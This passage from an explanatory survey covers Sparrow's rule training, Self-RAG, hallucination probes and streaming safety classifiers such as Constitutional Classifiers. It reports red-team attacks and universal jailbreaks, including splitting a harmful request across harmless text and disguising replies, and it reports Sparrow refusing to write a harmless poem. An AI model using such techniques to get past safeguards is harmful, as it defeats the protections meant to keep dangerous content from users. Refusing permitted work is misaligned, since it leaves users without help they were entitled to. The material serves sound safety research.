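Glaese and colleagues also trained versions with parts of this process missing. Rewarding only preference made people like the replies much more, but the model broke rules more often. Adding either the rule scores or the hostile conversations reduced violations, and using both reduced them most. People liked the combined version a little less than the preference-only version, but still clearly preferred it to prompted Chinchilla.

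### How often the evidence supports the reply

Raters found 78% of Sparrow's sourced replies both plausible and supported. The table compares Sparrow with earlier stages of its training, with and without choosing among eight replies. The last column is the product of the two before it and gives the share of all factual turns where the user received a supported answer. All figures are percentages.

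| Version | Gave evidence when needed | Supported and plausible when it did | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla with a prompt, one reply | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| The same, best of eight | 88 | 71 | 62 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, one reply | 84 | 57 | 48 |
| The same, best of eight | 91 | 76 | 69 |
| After reinforcement learning, best of two | 87 | 68 | 59 |
| The same, best of eight (Sparrow) | 84 | 78 | 66 |

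Choosing among eight replies improved every version. Adding reinforcement learning raised the share of supported replies only from 76% to 78%, which could be chance, and the model gave evidence somewhat less often. Most of the improvement in grounding therefore came from selection, much as it had in WebGPT.

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) says that Sparrow gives a plausible, supported answer 78% of the time "when asked a factual question". That figure is too high because it leaves out factual questions for which Sparrow gave no evidence. Counting those, it is about 66%. The 78% is also less precise than Glaese and colleagues report. They give a 90% margin of 2.8 points, but their formula gives 4.6 points for 220 replies.

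Sparrow's choice of whether to give evidence matched the raters' judgment in over 90% of 631 cases. In another 7%, raters had asked for evidence and Sparrow gave none, but about half the time they decided after reading the reply that it didn't need any. The remaining cases included some where Sparrow had correctly declined to answer a medical question and others where the search had found no good results.

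Sparrow also performed about as well as GopherCite, a model four times its size. On the 121 questions in GopherCite's test, raters found 54% of Sparrow's answers and 59% of GopherCite's supported and plausible, a difference well within chance. They nevertheless preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time.

### Accuracy and trust

The researchers checked accuracy separately. Participants asked factual questions in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with prompted Chinchilla, which couldn't search. Some of the researchers then looked up the claims in the replies, ignoring any evidence the chatbot had given.

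| | Prompted Chinchilla without search | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated true or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| Replies rated true | 44% | 63% |
| Conversations rated trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% |
| Conversations rated very trustworthy | 23% | 34% |

This is better evidence on factual accuracy than LaMDA's groundedness scores, but the people rating Sparrow had also built it, and they left out replies they were unsure about. The two chatbots also differ in their training and in whether they choose among eight replies, so the 19-point gain isn't due to search alone. A trivia test comes closer to isolating the effect of search because it compared the same trained model with and without evidence. Search improved accuracy for every group of questions.

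Participants could easily judge trustworthiness because Glaese and colleagues asked only for their impression. Trust rose along with accuracy, but the averages don't show whether people trusted the accurate conversations more than the inaccurate ones. Citing a source can also make a false answer more convincing. When a user asked for the fastest sport, Sparrow cited a website and named swimming, at 7.88 seconds per 100 metres, but 7.88 was a rating out of 10. The user asked whether someone had really swum that fast, and Sparrow replied that many people had.

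Another user asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. Sparrow answered that they burn the houses down, citing a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. If raters had been asked only whether the evidence supported the reply, they might well have approved it.

### What the 8% covers

Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, and DeepMind reports a rate roughly three times as high for prompted Chinchilla. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning lowered the violation rate. Sparrow, which used reinforcement learning and chose among eight replies, had the best combination of popularity and resistance to attack.

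The test counted only violations of the rule under attack, as judged by the participant who was attacking it. It covered 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out four about helpfulness, such as staying on topic, and a general rule against harmful statements. None of the 18 forbids explaining how to hurt someone, so the test did not measure whether Sparrow did this.

In an experiment with prompted Chinchilla, participants tried to provoke any kind of harm in 566 conversations, some of them with a deliberately less safe prompt. The researchers found at least 19 conversations with harms that no specific rule covered, including five with advice on killing or poisoning people and three with advice on suicide. In the test that produced the 8% figure, a reply like these would have counted only if it also broke the rule the participant was trying to make the model break. DeepMind described the rules as preliminary,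 and Glaese and colleagues warned that the rules would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

Sparrow also refused requests it could have fulfilled. When a user asked for a short rhyming poem about AI, it answered that it wasn't creative and could only answer questions. Such refusals don't count towards the violation rate, though they should lower the preference scores.

### Why five rules did not improve

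Sparrow resisted attacks better than the baselines for most of the 18 rules, but not for the rules against medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias) and insults. Glaese and colleagues offer three explanations.

The Sparrow researchers suspect that search supplied convincing support for replies that broke the rules. One participant told Sparrow that someone had slapped him, and asked how to sue. Sparrow found a legal website and told him he could sue for battery. After two more questions, it said the slap was assault. The participant rated this as definitely breaking the rule against legal advice, although every reply had a source.

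In another conversation, a participant tried to make Sparrow agree that men drive better than women. Sparrow declined three times without searching. When the participant then wrote that women can't park, Sparrow replied that, according to an article, researchers had found men "officially better" at parking. It was quoting a clickbait article out of context. The software also didn't block forums, where such opinions are easy to find.

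Sparrow's scoring may have favoured these replies. The preference model learned to reward factual claims with clear support, so well-sourced legal advice could score highly. If the formula included all 23 rules, breaking one would have lowered the total only slightly. This is a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't report violations of these rules with search turned off. Later experiments on other models directly tested how retrieved text affects safety.

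The second explanation is a lack of training data. The researchers limited the work on distressing subjects to protect the participants, and they write that all five rules had less data as a result. Their counts only partly fit this explanation. The rules on stereotypes, microaggressions and insults had between 515 and 562 ratings each, far fewer than the 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings. But the rule on medical advice had 1,168 and the one on legal advice 1,022, more than several rules that did improve. The rule against sexual aggression had only 284, yet it isn't among the five failures.

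The last explanation is that many of the raters who chose the preferred replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without realising it. The preference model would then learn to reward replies that the rule model penalises. This explanation fits medical and legal advice particularly well, since a person asking about a rash would probably like a direct answer.

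The explanations probably apply to different rules. Search and the raters' preferences could explain the medical and legal failures, while a lack of data could explain the insults, which hardly need a source. All three could have contributed to the stereotypes.

### Bias that no single reply reveals

The rule model scores one conversation at a time, so it can penalise Sparrow for claiming that women make bad scientists, but not for rarely mentioning women when people ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues call the second problem a distributional harm because it appears only across many replies.

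The bias tests use questions that a model can answer either in line with a stereotype or against it. The bias score is 1 if the answers always follow the stereotype, −1 if they always contradict it, and 0 if they are balanced. On questions about whom "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10. On a harder set of such questions, the models were about 36 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer fitted the stereotype, both before and after training.

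Another test, BBQ, includes questions that the given text doesn't answer, so the model should say that it doesn't know. For these questions, the researchers multiply the bias score by the share that the model answers anyway. This combined score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on average and in 10 of 11 categories, with large effects for disability, age and physical appearance.

Most of the increase came from the model guessing more often. It correctly declined to answer 87% of these questions before reinforcement learning but only 65% afterwards, so the share it answered almost tripled, from 13% to 35%. Dividing the combined scores by these shares gives a rough bias of 0.38 before training and 0.29 after, so the guesses apparently became no more stereotyped. The model probably guessed more because raters preferred confident answers and the preference model learned to reward them.

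The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. The prompted model declined to answer any of these questions without examples, so the researchers first showed it five correctly answered questions.

Search had mixed effects on fairness between groups. The researchers checked whether accuracy depended on the gender, country or occupation of the people in a question. On questions taken from Google searches, accuracy varied significantly with gender and occupation only when the trained model had search evidence. On trivia questions, evidence removed a difference in accuracy between countries.

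## Self-RAG and hallucination probes: classifier signals for factual support

A classifier can usually recognise an insult from its wording, but it needs other information to judge a factual claim, because an invented birthday looks just like a real one. Self-RAG, a system from 2023, compares each sentence with a retrieved passage. Hallucination probes instead check the model's internal state for signs that it is making something up.

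### Ratings as extra words

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds a few special tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 language models. Each token stands for a judgement, and the model predicts it like any other token.

| Judgement | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Would a search help with the next sentence? | Yes, no, or keep using the last passage |
| Is this passage relevant to the request? | Relevant or irrelevant |
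| Does the passage support the sentence? | Fully, partially or not at all |
| Is the reply useful? | 1 to 5 |

Self-RAG writes its reply one sentence at a time. Before each sentence, it predicts whether a search would help, and the software searches if the probability of "yes" relative to "no" exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 in most of the tests. The search usually returns five or ten passages. For each passage separately, the model rates its relevance, writes a candidate next sentence, and rates that sentence for support and usefulness. The software scores the candidates, continues from the best two, and finally sends the highest-scoring version. Unlike Sparrow, Self-RAG can use a different passage for each sentence.

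The judgements originally came from GPT-4. Asai and colleagues collected between about 4,000 and 19,000 examples of each kind of judgement and trained a second copy of Llama 2, the critic, to imitate them. The critic then inserted ratings into about 146,000 training examples, and Self-RAG was trained on these to generate both text and ratings, so it does not need the critic to answer users.

Errors can enter both in GPT-4's ratings and in the critic's predictions of them. The researchers agreed with 90% of the GPT-4 support ratings they checked, but they checked only 20. The critic matched GPT-4 on 93.5% of support ratings, 80.2% of relevance ratings and 73.5% of usefulness ratings. The paper reports agreement above 90% for most kinds of judgement, but its own figures show this for only two of the four.

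### How a fluent sentence loses

With the default weights, a candidate sentence's score is

score = p + 1.0 · s_rel + 1.0 · s_sup + 0.5 · s_use

Here p is the probability of the sentence given the request, the passage and the sentences before it. The relevance score s_rel is the probability of "relevant". The support score s_sup is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported". The usefulness score s_use is the average of the five usefulness levels, valued at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, weighted by the model's probabilities.

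Suppose a user asks who designed the lighthouse at Cape Harrow, an invented place. The search finds a travel page about the view and a local history page that names Thomas Orde as the architect. Given the travel page, the model writes "The great engineer Robert Stevenson designed it", because that name is common in texts about lighthouses. Given the history page, it writes "The plans are by one Thomas Orde." The numbers below are also invented. The product of the token probabilities for a whole sentence would be close to 0 and would hardly affect the sum, so p is an average per token.

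| | Stevenson | Orde |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Support | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Usefulness, halved | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| **Score** | **2.05** | **2.60** |

The supported sentence scores higher overall, although it is less fluent. Without the support score, the Stevenson sentence would score higher, by 1.90 to 1.70. The usefulness rating can't prevent this, because Asai and colleagues define a useful reply as one that seems helpful and informative, whether or not it is factual.

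### What the ratings contributed

The table compares the 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG with a Llama 2 model of the same size. The Llama 2 model was trained on the same examples, but without the passages or ratings, and received search results only during the test. The last column shows the 2023 version of ChatGPT with search results. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Llama 2 with search | Self-RAG | ChatGPT with search |
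|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 48.7 | 54.9 | 50.8 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 57.3 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| Judging health claims true or false (PubHealth) | 64.3 | 72.4 | 54.7 |
| Long answers: expected facts included (ASQA) | 31.0 | 30.0 | 40.7 |
| Long answers: citation precision (ASQA) | 5.0 | 66.9 | 65.1 |

Citation precision measures whether the cited passages support the claims. On the long answers, it rose from 5.0% to 66.9%, which makes Self-RAG's claims much easier for a user to check. The share of expected facts that the answers included stayed about the same. Part of the gain in citation precision came from Self-RAG's training with passages, which the comparison model did not have.

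Asai and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing some and retraining it on 50,000 examples. One version learned without passages or ratings. Another always received the top search result but had no ratings. Both did much worse than the complete system. However, the second version also couldn't choose among passages or decide when to search, so its poor result doesn't show how much the support rating contributes.

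The tests that changed the scoring without retraining are clearer. Always using the top passage sharply lowered results on PopQA and ASQA. Removing only the support rating lowered results on ASQA, where the researchers tested 150 questions. The evidence is therefore stronger for choosing among several passages than for the support rating in particular.

A developer can change the weights at any time. Giving support more weight raised citation precision but lowered MAUVE, an automatic measure of fluency. Asai and colleagues explain that longer, more fluent text tends to contain more claims that the sources don't fully support. The smaller Self-RAG sometimes beats the larger one on factual precision (81.2 to 80.2 for biographies) because it often writes less. Raising the search threshold, so that the model searches less often, reduced accuracy more on PopQA than on PubHealth.

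### Supported, but by what?

The support rating measures whether the retrieved text supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. If the history page were wrong about Thomas Orde, the sentence naming him would get the same score.

Self-RAG may be especially vulnerable to bad passages because it relies so heavily on retrieved text. For questions that several models had answered correctly, Asai and colleagues checked whether the answer appeared in the retrieved text. It was missing in only 2% of cases for Self-RAG, compared with 15% to 20% for the other models, whose answers in those cases must have come from training. This makes Self-RAG's answers easy to verify, but it also suggests that the model seldom uses what it learned in training when the search fails.

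Self-RAG can also rate an answer as fully supported when the passage does not support it. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, it answered Sam Harris and gave this rating, but the passage was about *Lying*, a different book. In another example, which the paper presents as a success, a user asked when Sunday became the seventh day of the week. Self-RAG answered that this happened in 321, when the emperor Constantine made Sunday a day of rest, and rated the answer as fully supported. The printed passage mentions the day of rest but not Sunday becoming the seventh day.

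Self-RAG can output an error even when it rates the sentence correctly. In one example, it wrote that the banker Rory Tapner had run the private bank Coutts since 2010, although according to the accompanying passage he stepped down in 2015. It rated the sentence as contradicted by the passage but kept it in the output. The score only ranks the candidates, so a contradicted sentence can still come first if the others score lower. Asai and colleagues point out that a developer can instead discard every sentence rated as unsupported, much as LaMDA discards unsafe drafts.

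The Self-RAG paper also acknowledges that the model can still make claims that its citations don't fully support, and expresses hope that the support ratings will help users find such errors. The ratings can't help where they are missing. A biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov claimed without support that he was born in Moscow and headed a producers' guild, and neither sentence has a support rating in the printed output.

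A later method, Corrective RAG, checks the retrieved documents before the model writes anything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an evaluator that grades each document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If none is correct, the system searches the web. Otherwise, it removes irrelevant sentences from the documents. Corrective RAG can therefore replace a poor set of passages, while Self-RAG can only pick the best sentence the model generated from the passages it retrieved.

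### Reading the model's internal state

A passage isn't always available, and checking every claim in a long reply against search results can take dozens of queries. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses search only to train a detector, which then runs without sources while the model writes.

A linear probe reads the hidden state, the list of numbers in which the model represents the text so far. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

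probability that token i is part of an invention = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the hidden state at token i, w and b are the probe's learned parameters, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The hidden state comes from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The probe scores only the token the model has just written, unlike Director's classifier head, which scores every possible next token.

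A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights, which help the earlier layers produce a hidden state that the probe can classify more easily.

The probe looks for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, rather than false claims. A claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence, but an entity has a clear start and end, so the probe can flag it immediately. Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits. Training therefore shifts gradually from judging every token to judging only the highest score within each entity.

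### Labels from a web search

Obeso and colleagues collected examples of hallucination by asking models for long answers, with as many specific details as possible, about specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search, then listed the entities in each answer, looked them up, and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". They counted the last two as hallucinations. They trained the main probes on about 25,000 answers from five models.

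Obeso and colleagues tested these labels in two ways. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 729 of them (80.6%) but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. It correctly labelled every altered entity it checked, and missed the other 175 because it never selected them for checking. The researchers warn that labels for real answers may be less accurate, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

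A probe trained on these labels also learns their errors. Since "insufficient information" counts as invention, a true fact about a little-known person gets the same label as a fabricated one. The probe may therefore learn to flag obscure facts in general. Claude was also told to ignore small technicalities, so the training data contains few minor mistakes labeled as errors.

The researchers give tokens inside labelled entities ten times the weight of other tokens, so training barely penalises a probe for flagging a fabrication that Claude missed. The weighting does not correct for true facts that Claude labelled as false.

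### Probes against uncertainty

The simplest alternative to a probe is to measure the model's uncertainty when it generates a token. Perplexity is high when the model gave its chosen token a low probability, and entropy is high when it spread probability across many tokens. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead of tokens. The system generates ten alternative continuations, another model groups those that mean the same thing, and a wide spread across groups suggests the model was guessing.

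The table shows the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B. The AUC is the chance that a method gives a random invented entity a higher score than a random supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For trivia and mathematics, the comparison is between wrong and right answers.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
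| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes have their largest lead on long answers, probably because a long answer can continue in many true ways, so uncertainty about the next word is a poor predictor of whether that word will be false. On a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.94 to 0.92) and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on mathematics, but the LoRA probe still scored highest in every setting. Asking the models whether their own sentences contained made-up content worked fairly well for trivia (0.81 to 0.89) but poorly for long answers (0.58 to 0.68).

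For the long factual and medical answers, the test labels came from the same process as the training labels, so the probe is marked correct when it repeats Claude's labeling mistakes. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 answers, and the scores rose slightly, but this is a weak check because the two Claude models could easily make the same mistakes. The trivia and mathematics tests give better evidence because they compare the model's answers with known correct ones. However, the trivia test is easier than ordinary use because it includes only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

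A probe with a high AUC can still make many errors. When the LoRA probe's threshold is set to flag 10% of the supported entities in long answers, it catches 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 100 entities, 20 of them invented, it would catch about 14, miss about 6, and wrongly flag 8 supported ones.

Probes also work on text by other models, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of their results on their own model's answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect general features of factuality. Since a probe works without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, it does not rely only on that model's internal uncertainty. It may partly recognise the kinds of detail that models tend to invent, such as page numbers in a citation.

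A model can make a false claim using only real entities, such as saying that a real senator blocked a real treaty when he didn't. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases, so the probe has some examples to learn from, but Obeso and colleagues name these false connections as the method's main limitation. They also didn't train the probe to detect when a reply contradicts a retrieved passage, which Self-RAG's support rating checks.

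Training a LoRA probe can also damage the model it monitors. When a probe was trained on Llama-3.1-8B without a safeguard, GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model to the original in only 35.9% of comparisons, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions raised these figures to 52.8% and 71.2% and hardly changed the AUC.

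### When a flag stops the answer

Obeso and colleagues then used the probe to interrupt five models as they answered short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark without search. As soon as any token's score passed 0.5, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

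Multiplying the two percentages shows what happened to the answers. The table gives the results per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

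None of the models gave more correct answers than before. Their accuracy improved only because they answered fewer questions. The probe blocked 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of the correct ones. This is still better than chance, since blocking answers at random would have left accuracy on the remaining ones unchanged.

For Llama-3.3-70B, using the probe loses 116 correct answers but avoids 454 wrong ones, so it helps if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the probe raises the model's total from −337 to about 1. With a penalty of nine points, for users who need 90% confidence, even the monitored model scores far below one that never answers.

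Obeso and colleagues call the current approach impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness, and present the experiment as a proof of concept. The models were already weak at these questions, so the probe had many wrong answers to remove.

Stopping at the first flag would be even less practical for long replies. If the probe wrongly flagged one true entity in ten, independently each time, a completely accurate reply with 20 entities would have an 88% chance of being stopped. Highlighting the doubtful details makes more sense for long replies.

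### Searching instead of giving up

A flag could also start a search. A false alarm would then delay the answer instead of withholding a correct one, so the system could tolerate more false alarms. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests that such monitoring could be fast enough, since its probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating an answer took 4.3 seconds. The hidden state is available before the model selects the next token, which leaves time to intervene. However, the probes learned from imprecise labels, and the hidden states of true and invented answers overlapped.

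Several projects from 2026 use a model's uncertainty or internal state to control retrieval. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) calculates an uncertainty score between reasoning steps and fetches more text based on it. This gives finer control than deciding once per question and requires no reinforcement learning.

Uncertainty alone doesn't show that a search will help, because the web may not have the answer either. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) introduces Internal Prober, which compares the model's hidden states with and without the retrieved passages in the input to estimate how much the passages would improve the answer. Before generating an answer, the system can use this estimate to decide whether to include the passages. This avoids generating two answers, but the system still has to run the search first.

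The model can also trigger a search itself. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) prompts the model to write a query whenever it detects a gap in its knowledge, then pauses it, runs the search and inserts the results. The paper compares this method with a single search at the start and with no search. Its full title qualifies the benefit with "but mostly if it's not used".

Most of these methods need access to the model's internal state, which companies rarely give to outsiders. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this need by having a separate, open model read the finished answer together with its source passage. A linear probe on that second model then estimates whether the answer is faithful to the passage. The probe takes less than half a millisecond, so running the second model accounts for nearly all the computation. Like Self-RAG's support rating, the probe can't detect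 an error in the passage itself.

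## Classifiers that read a reply as it streams

Obeso and colleagues' hallucination probe could interrupt an answer as soon as one token looked invented. Companies now use similar interruptions to keep chat assistants from giving dangerous instructions. Most assistants stream their replies, so users read each word moments after the model writes it. BlenderBot 3's final check doesn't suit streaming, because it has to run on the complete reply before the user can see any of it.

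Streaming guards usually check the user's message first and then the reply. If the message passes, a second check scores the unfinished reply as each token arrives and stops the reply when the score exceeds a threshold.

A streaming guard scores words that the model has already written and the user may already have read. Director acts earlier and steers the reply by changing the probability of each next word. Because a streaming guard leaves those probabilities unchanged, it can't make a harmless reply blander or repair a bad one.

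### Training data from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers were mainly meant to block universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field. Building a weapon takes many steps, so a method that works for only one question is much less useful.

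The training data starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. One part names harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and another names harmless ones, such as school chemistry or common medications. A model without safety training writes requests on each topic, along with harmful and harmless replies. Other models then translate and reword these examples and invent attacks to add to them.

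LaMDA's safety classifier learned from replies that crowdworkers had labelled one by one. With a constitution, developers can change a rule and generate new examples without collecting more human labels. The list of harmless topics matters as much as the list of harmful ones, because without it the classifier could learn to treat any mention of chemistry as dangerous.

### A score after every token

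The input classifier reads the whole message and gives one verdict. The output classifier is a language model with an added output layer, which estimates after each token whether the complete reply will be harmful. Training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the estimate after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as p_t moves away from y. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. It helps keep the classifier from overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

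At first, p_t is the score at token t. As training continues, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace it with the highest score so far. Suppose a harmless reply gets the scores 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. When each score is judged separately, only the second is a serious error. With the running maximum, the scores become 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so training penalises the same spike three times. This matches how the guard is used, because once a high score has stopped a reply, later low scores can't restore it. The change has to be gradual because, with the maximum, the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

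### What the first version blocked and cost

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who could break a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

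For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used a smaller model, expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and limited the rules to chemical weapons. This version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It increased the computation needed for each reply by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of attacks that used techniques absent from its training data, while Claude without classifiers blocked 14%.

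Human attackers tested only the version that refused too much. The usable version was tested only against a prepared set of attacks, which could not be adapted to it.

On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with only its own safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both an input and an output classifier. The input classifier stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. The 14% figure is probably so low because many participants had reworded their questions until they were no longer very dangerous.

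### How small errors add up

*NExT-Guard* (2026), a streaming safeguard, uses the usual scoring rule, which counts a reply as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. A long reply therefore gives the guard many chances to make a mistake.

Suppose a harmless token triggers the guard with probability 0.0001, independently of all the others. The chance that a harmless 500-token reply gets stopped is

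1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

For a reply of 5,000 tokens, the chance of a wrongful stop is 39%. To wrongly stop only 0.05% of 500-token replies, the guard could err on no more than one token in a million.

One remedy is to require two triggers in a row. If errors were independent, any given pair of neighbouring tokens would trigger the guard with probability 0.0001², and it would stop only about one harmless reply in 200,000. The real rate is much higher because neighbouring tokens share a context. For example, when a nurse asks which painkillers are dangerous together, the whole passage about overdoses may get high scores.

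If the error rate per token stays the same but half of all false triggers are instead followed immediately by another, a single-trigger rule would stop about 2.5% of harmless 500-token replies, and the two-trigger rule about 1.2%. With this clustering, the single-trigger rule stops fewer harmless replies than in the first calculation, but the benefit of smoothing also shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of two.

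Another remedy is to smooth the scores by averaging them over the last 16 tokens, which prevents isolated false alarms but takes slightly longer to stop a harmful reply. Suppose the guard scores harmless tokens at −8 and stops the reply when the average exceeds 0. If it wrongly scores one token at 4, the average rises only to −7.25 and the reply continues. If the reply turns harmful and every new token scores 4, the average passes 0 after 11 tokens.

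A second classifier that checks flagged replies can help with errors that come in clusters. If the first classifier flags 4.9% of harmless replies and a more accurate one wrongly confirms 1% of those, users lose only about 0.05% of harmless replies. The second classifier helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If both flag replies because they contain the word "overdose", a nurse who asks about overdoses still won't get an answer.

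False alarms also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so the average increase across all traffic understates the effect on chemists.

### A cheap probe, then a larger classifier

Later tests exposed two weaknesses in the classifiers from 2025. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only when read with the request. Such tricks also make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%.

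Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an exchange classifier, which reads each new part of the reply together with the request. It used 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they next had a smaller model check every exchange and pass about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The smaller model accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation because it read everything.

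The final version replaces the smaller model with a linear probe. The probe adds almost no computation because it reads hidden states that the chatbot has already computed, from all of its layers. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Like FUDGE, a probe trained on the label of the whole reply learns how often replies with a given opening turn harmful. FUDGE needs that forecast to choose a better next word, but a probe that uses it to stop replies will interrupt harmless text.

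Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the penalty at each token a different weight:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the average score over the 16 tokens up to t, the sum runs over all scored positions s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If three positions in a harmful reply score −4, −2 and 3, the last gets 99% of the weight at τ = 1. Low scores early in the reply therefore add almost no penalty, as long as the probe gives a high score once the harmful content appears. In a harmless reply, the same formula puts most of the penalty on the highest score, which is the one most likely to cause a false alarm. In tests on recorded attacks, averaging and weighting each helped, and using both worked best.

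In use, the probe scores the reply continuously, with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and calculates

final score = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The system uses both scores because the two models make fairly different mistakes. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so it would work poorly on its own.

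The table compares the systems' compute use relative to the older pair of classifiers, not to the model that writes the replies. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
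| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest improvement was in compute use. The paper contrasts its final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but those figures come from different systems with different rules. In its own comparison, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the systems that used more compute had even lower rates. During a month of live use, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

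The evidence for better protection is weaker because the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover three or four serious vulnerabilities on average, but by chance they would uncover one or none about 12% of the time. Specialists outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

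Google uses probes in its Gemini assistant too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on user messages that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their system uses the probe's result when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the remaining messages to a larger model. Sending about 8% of messages to the larger model produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

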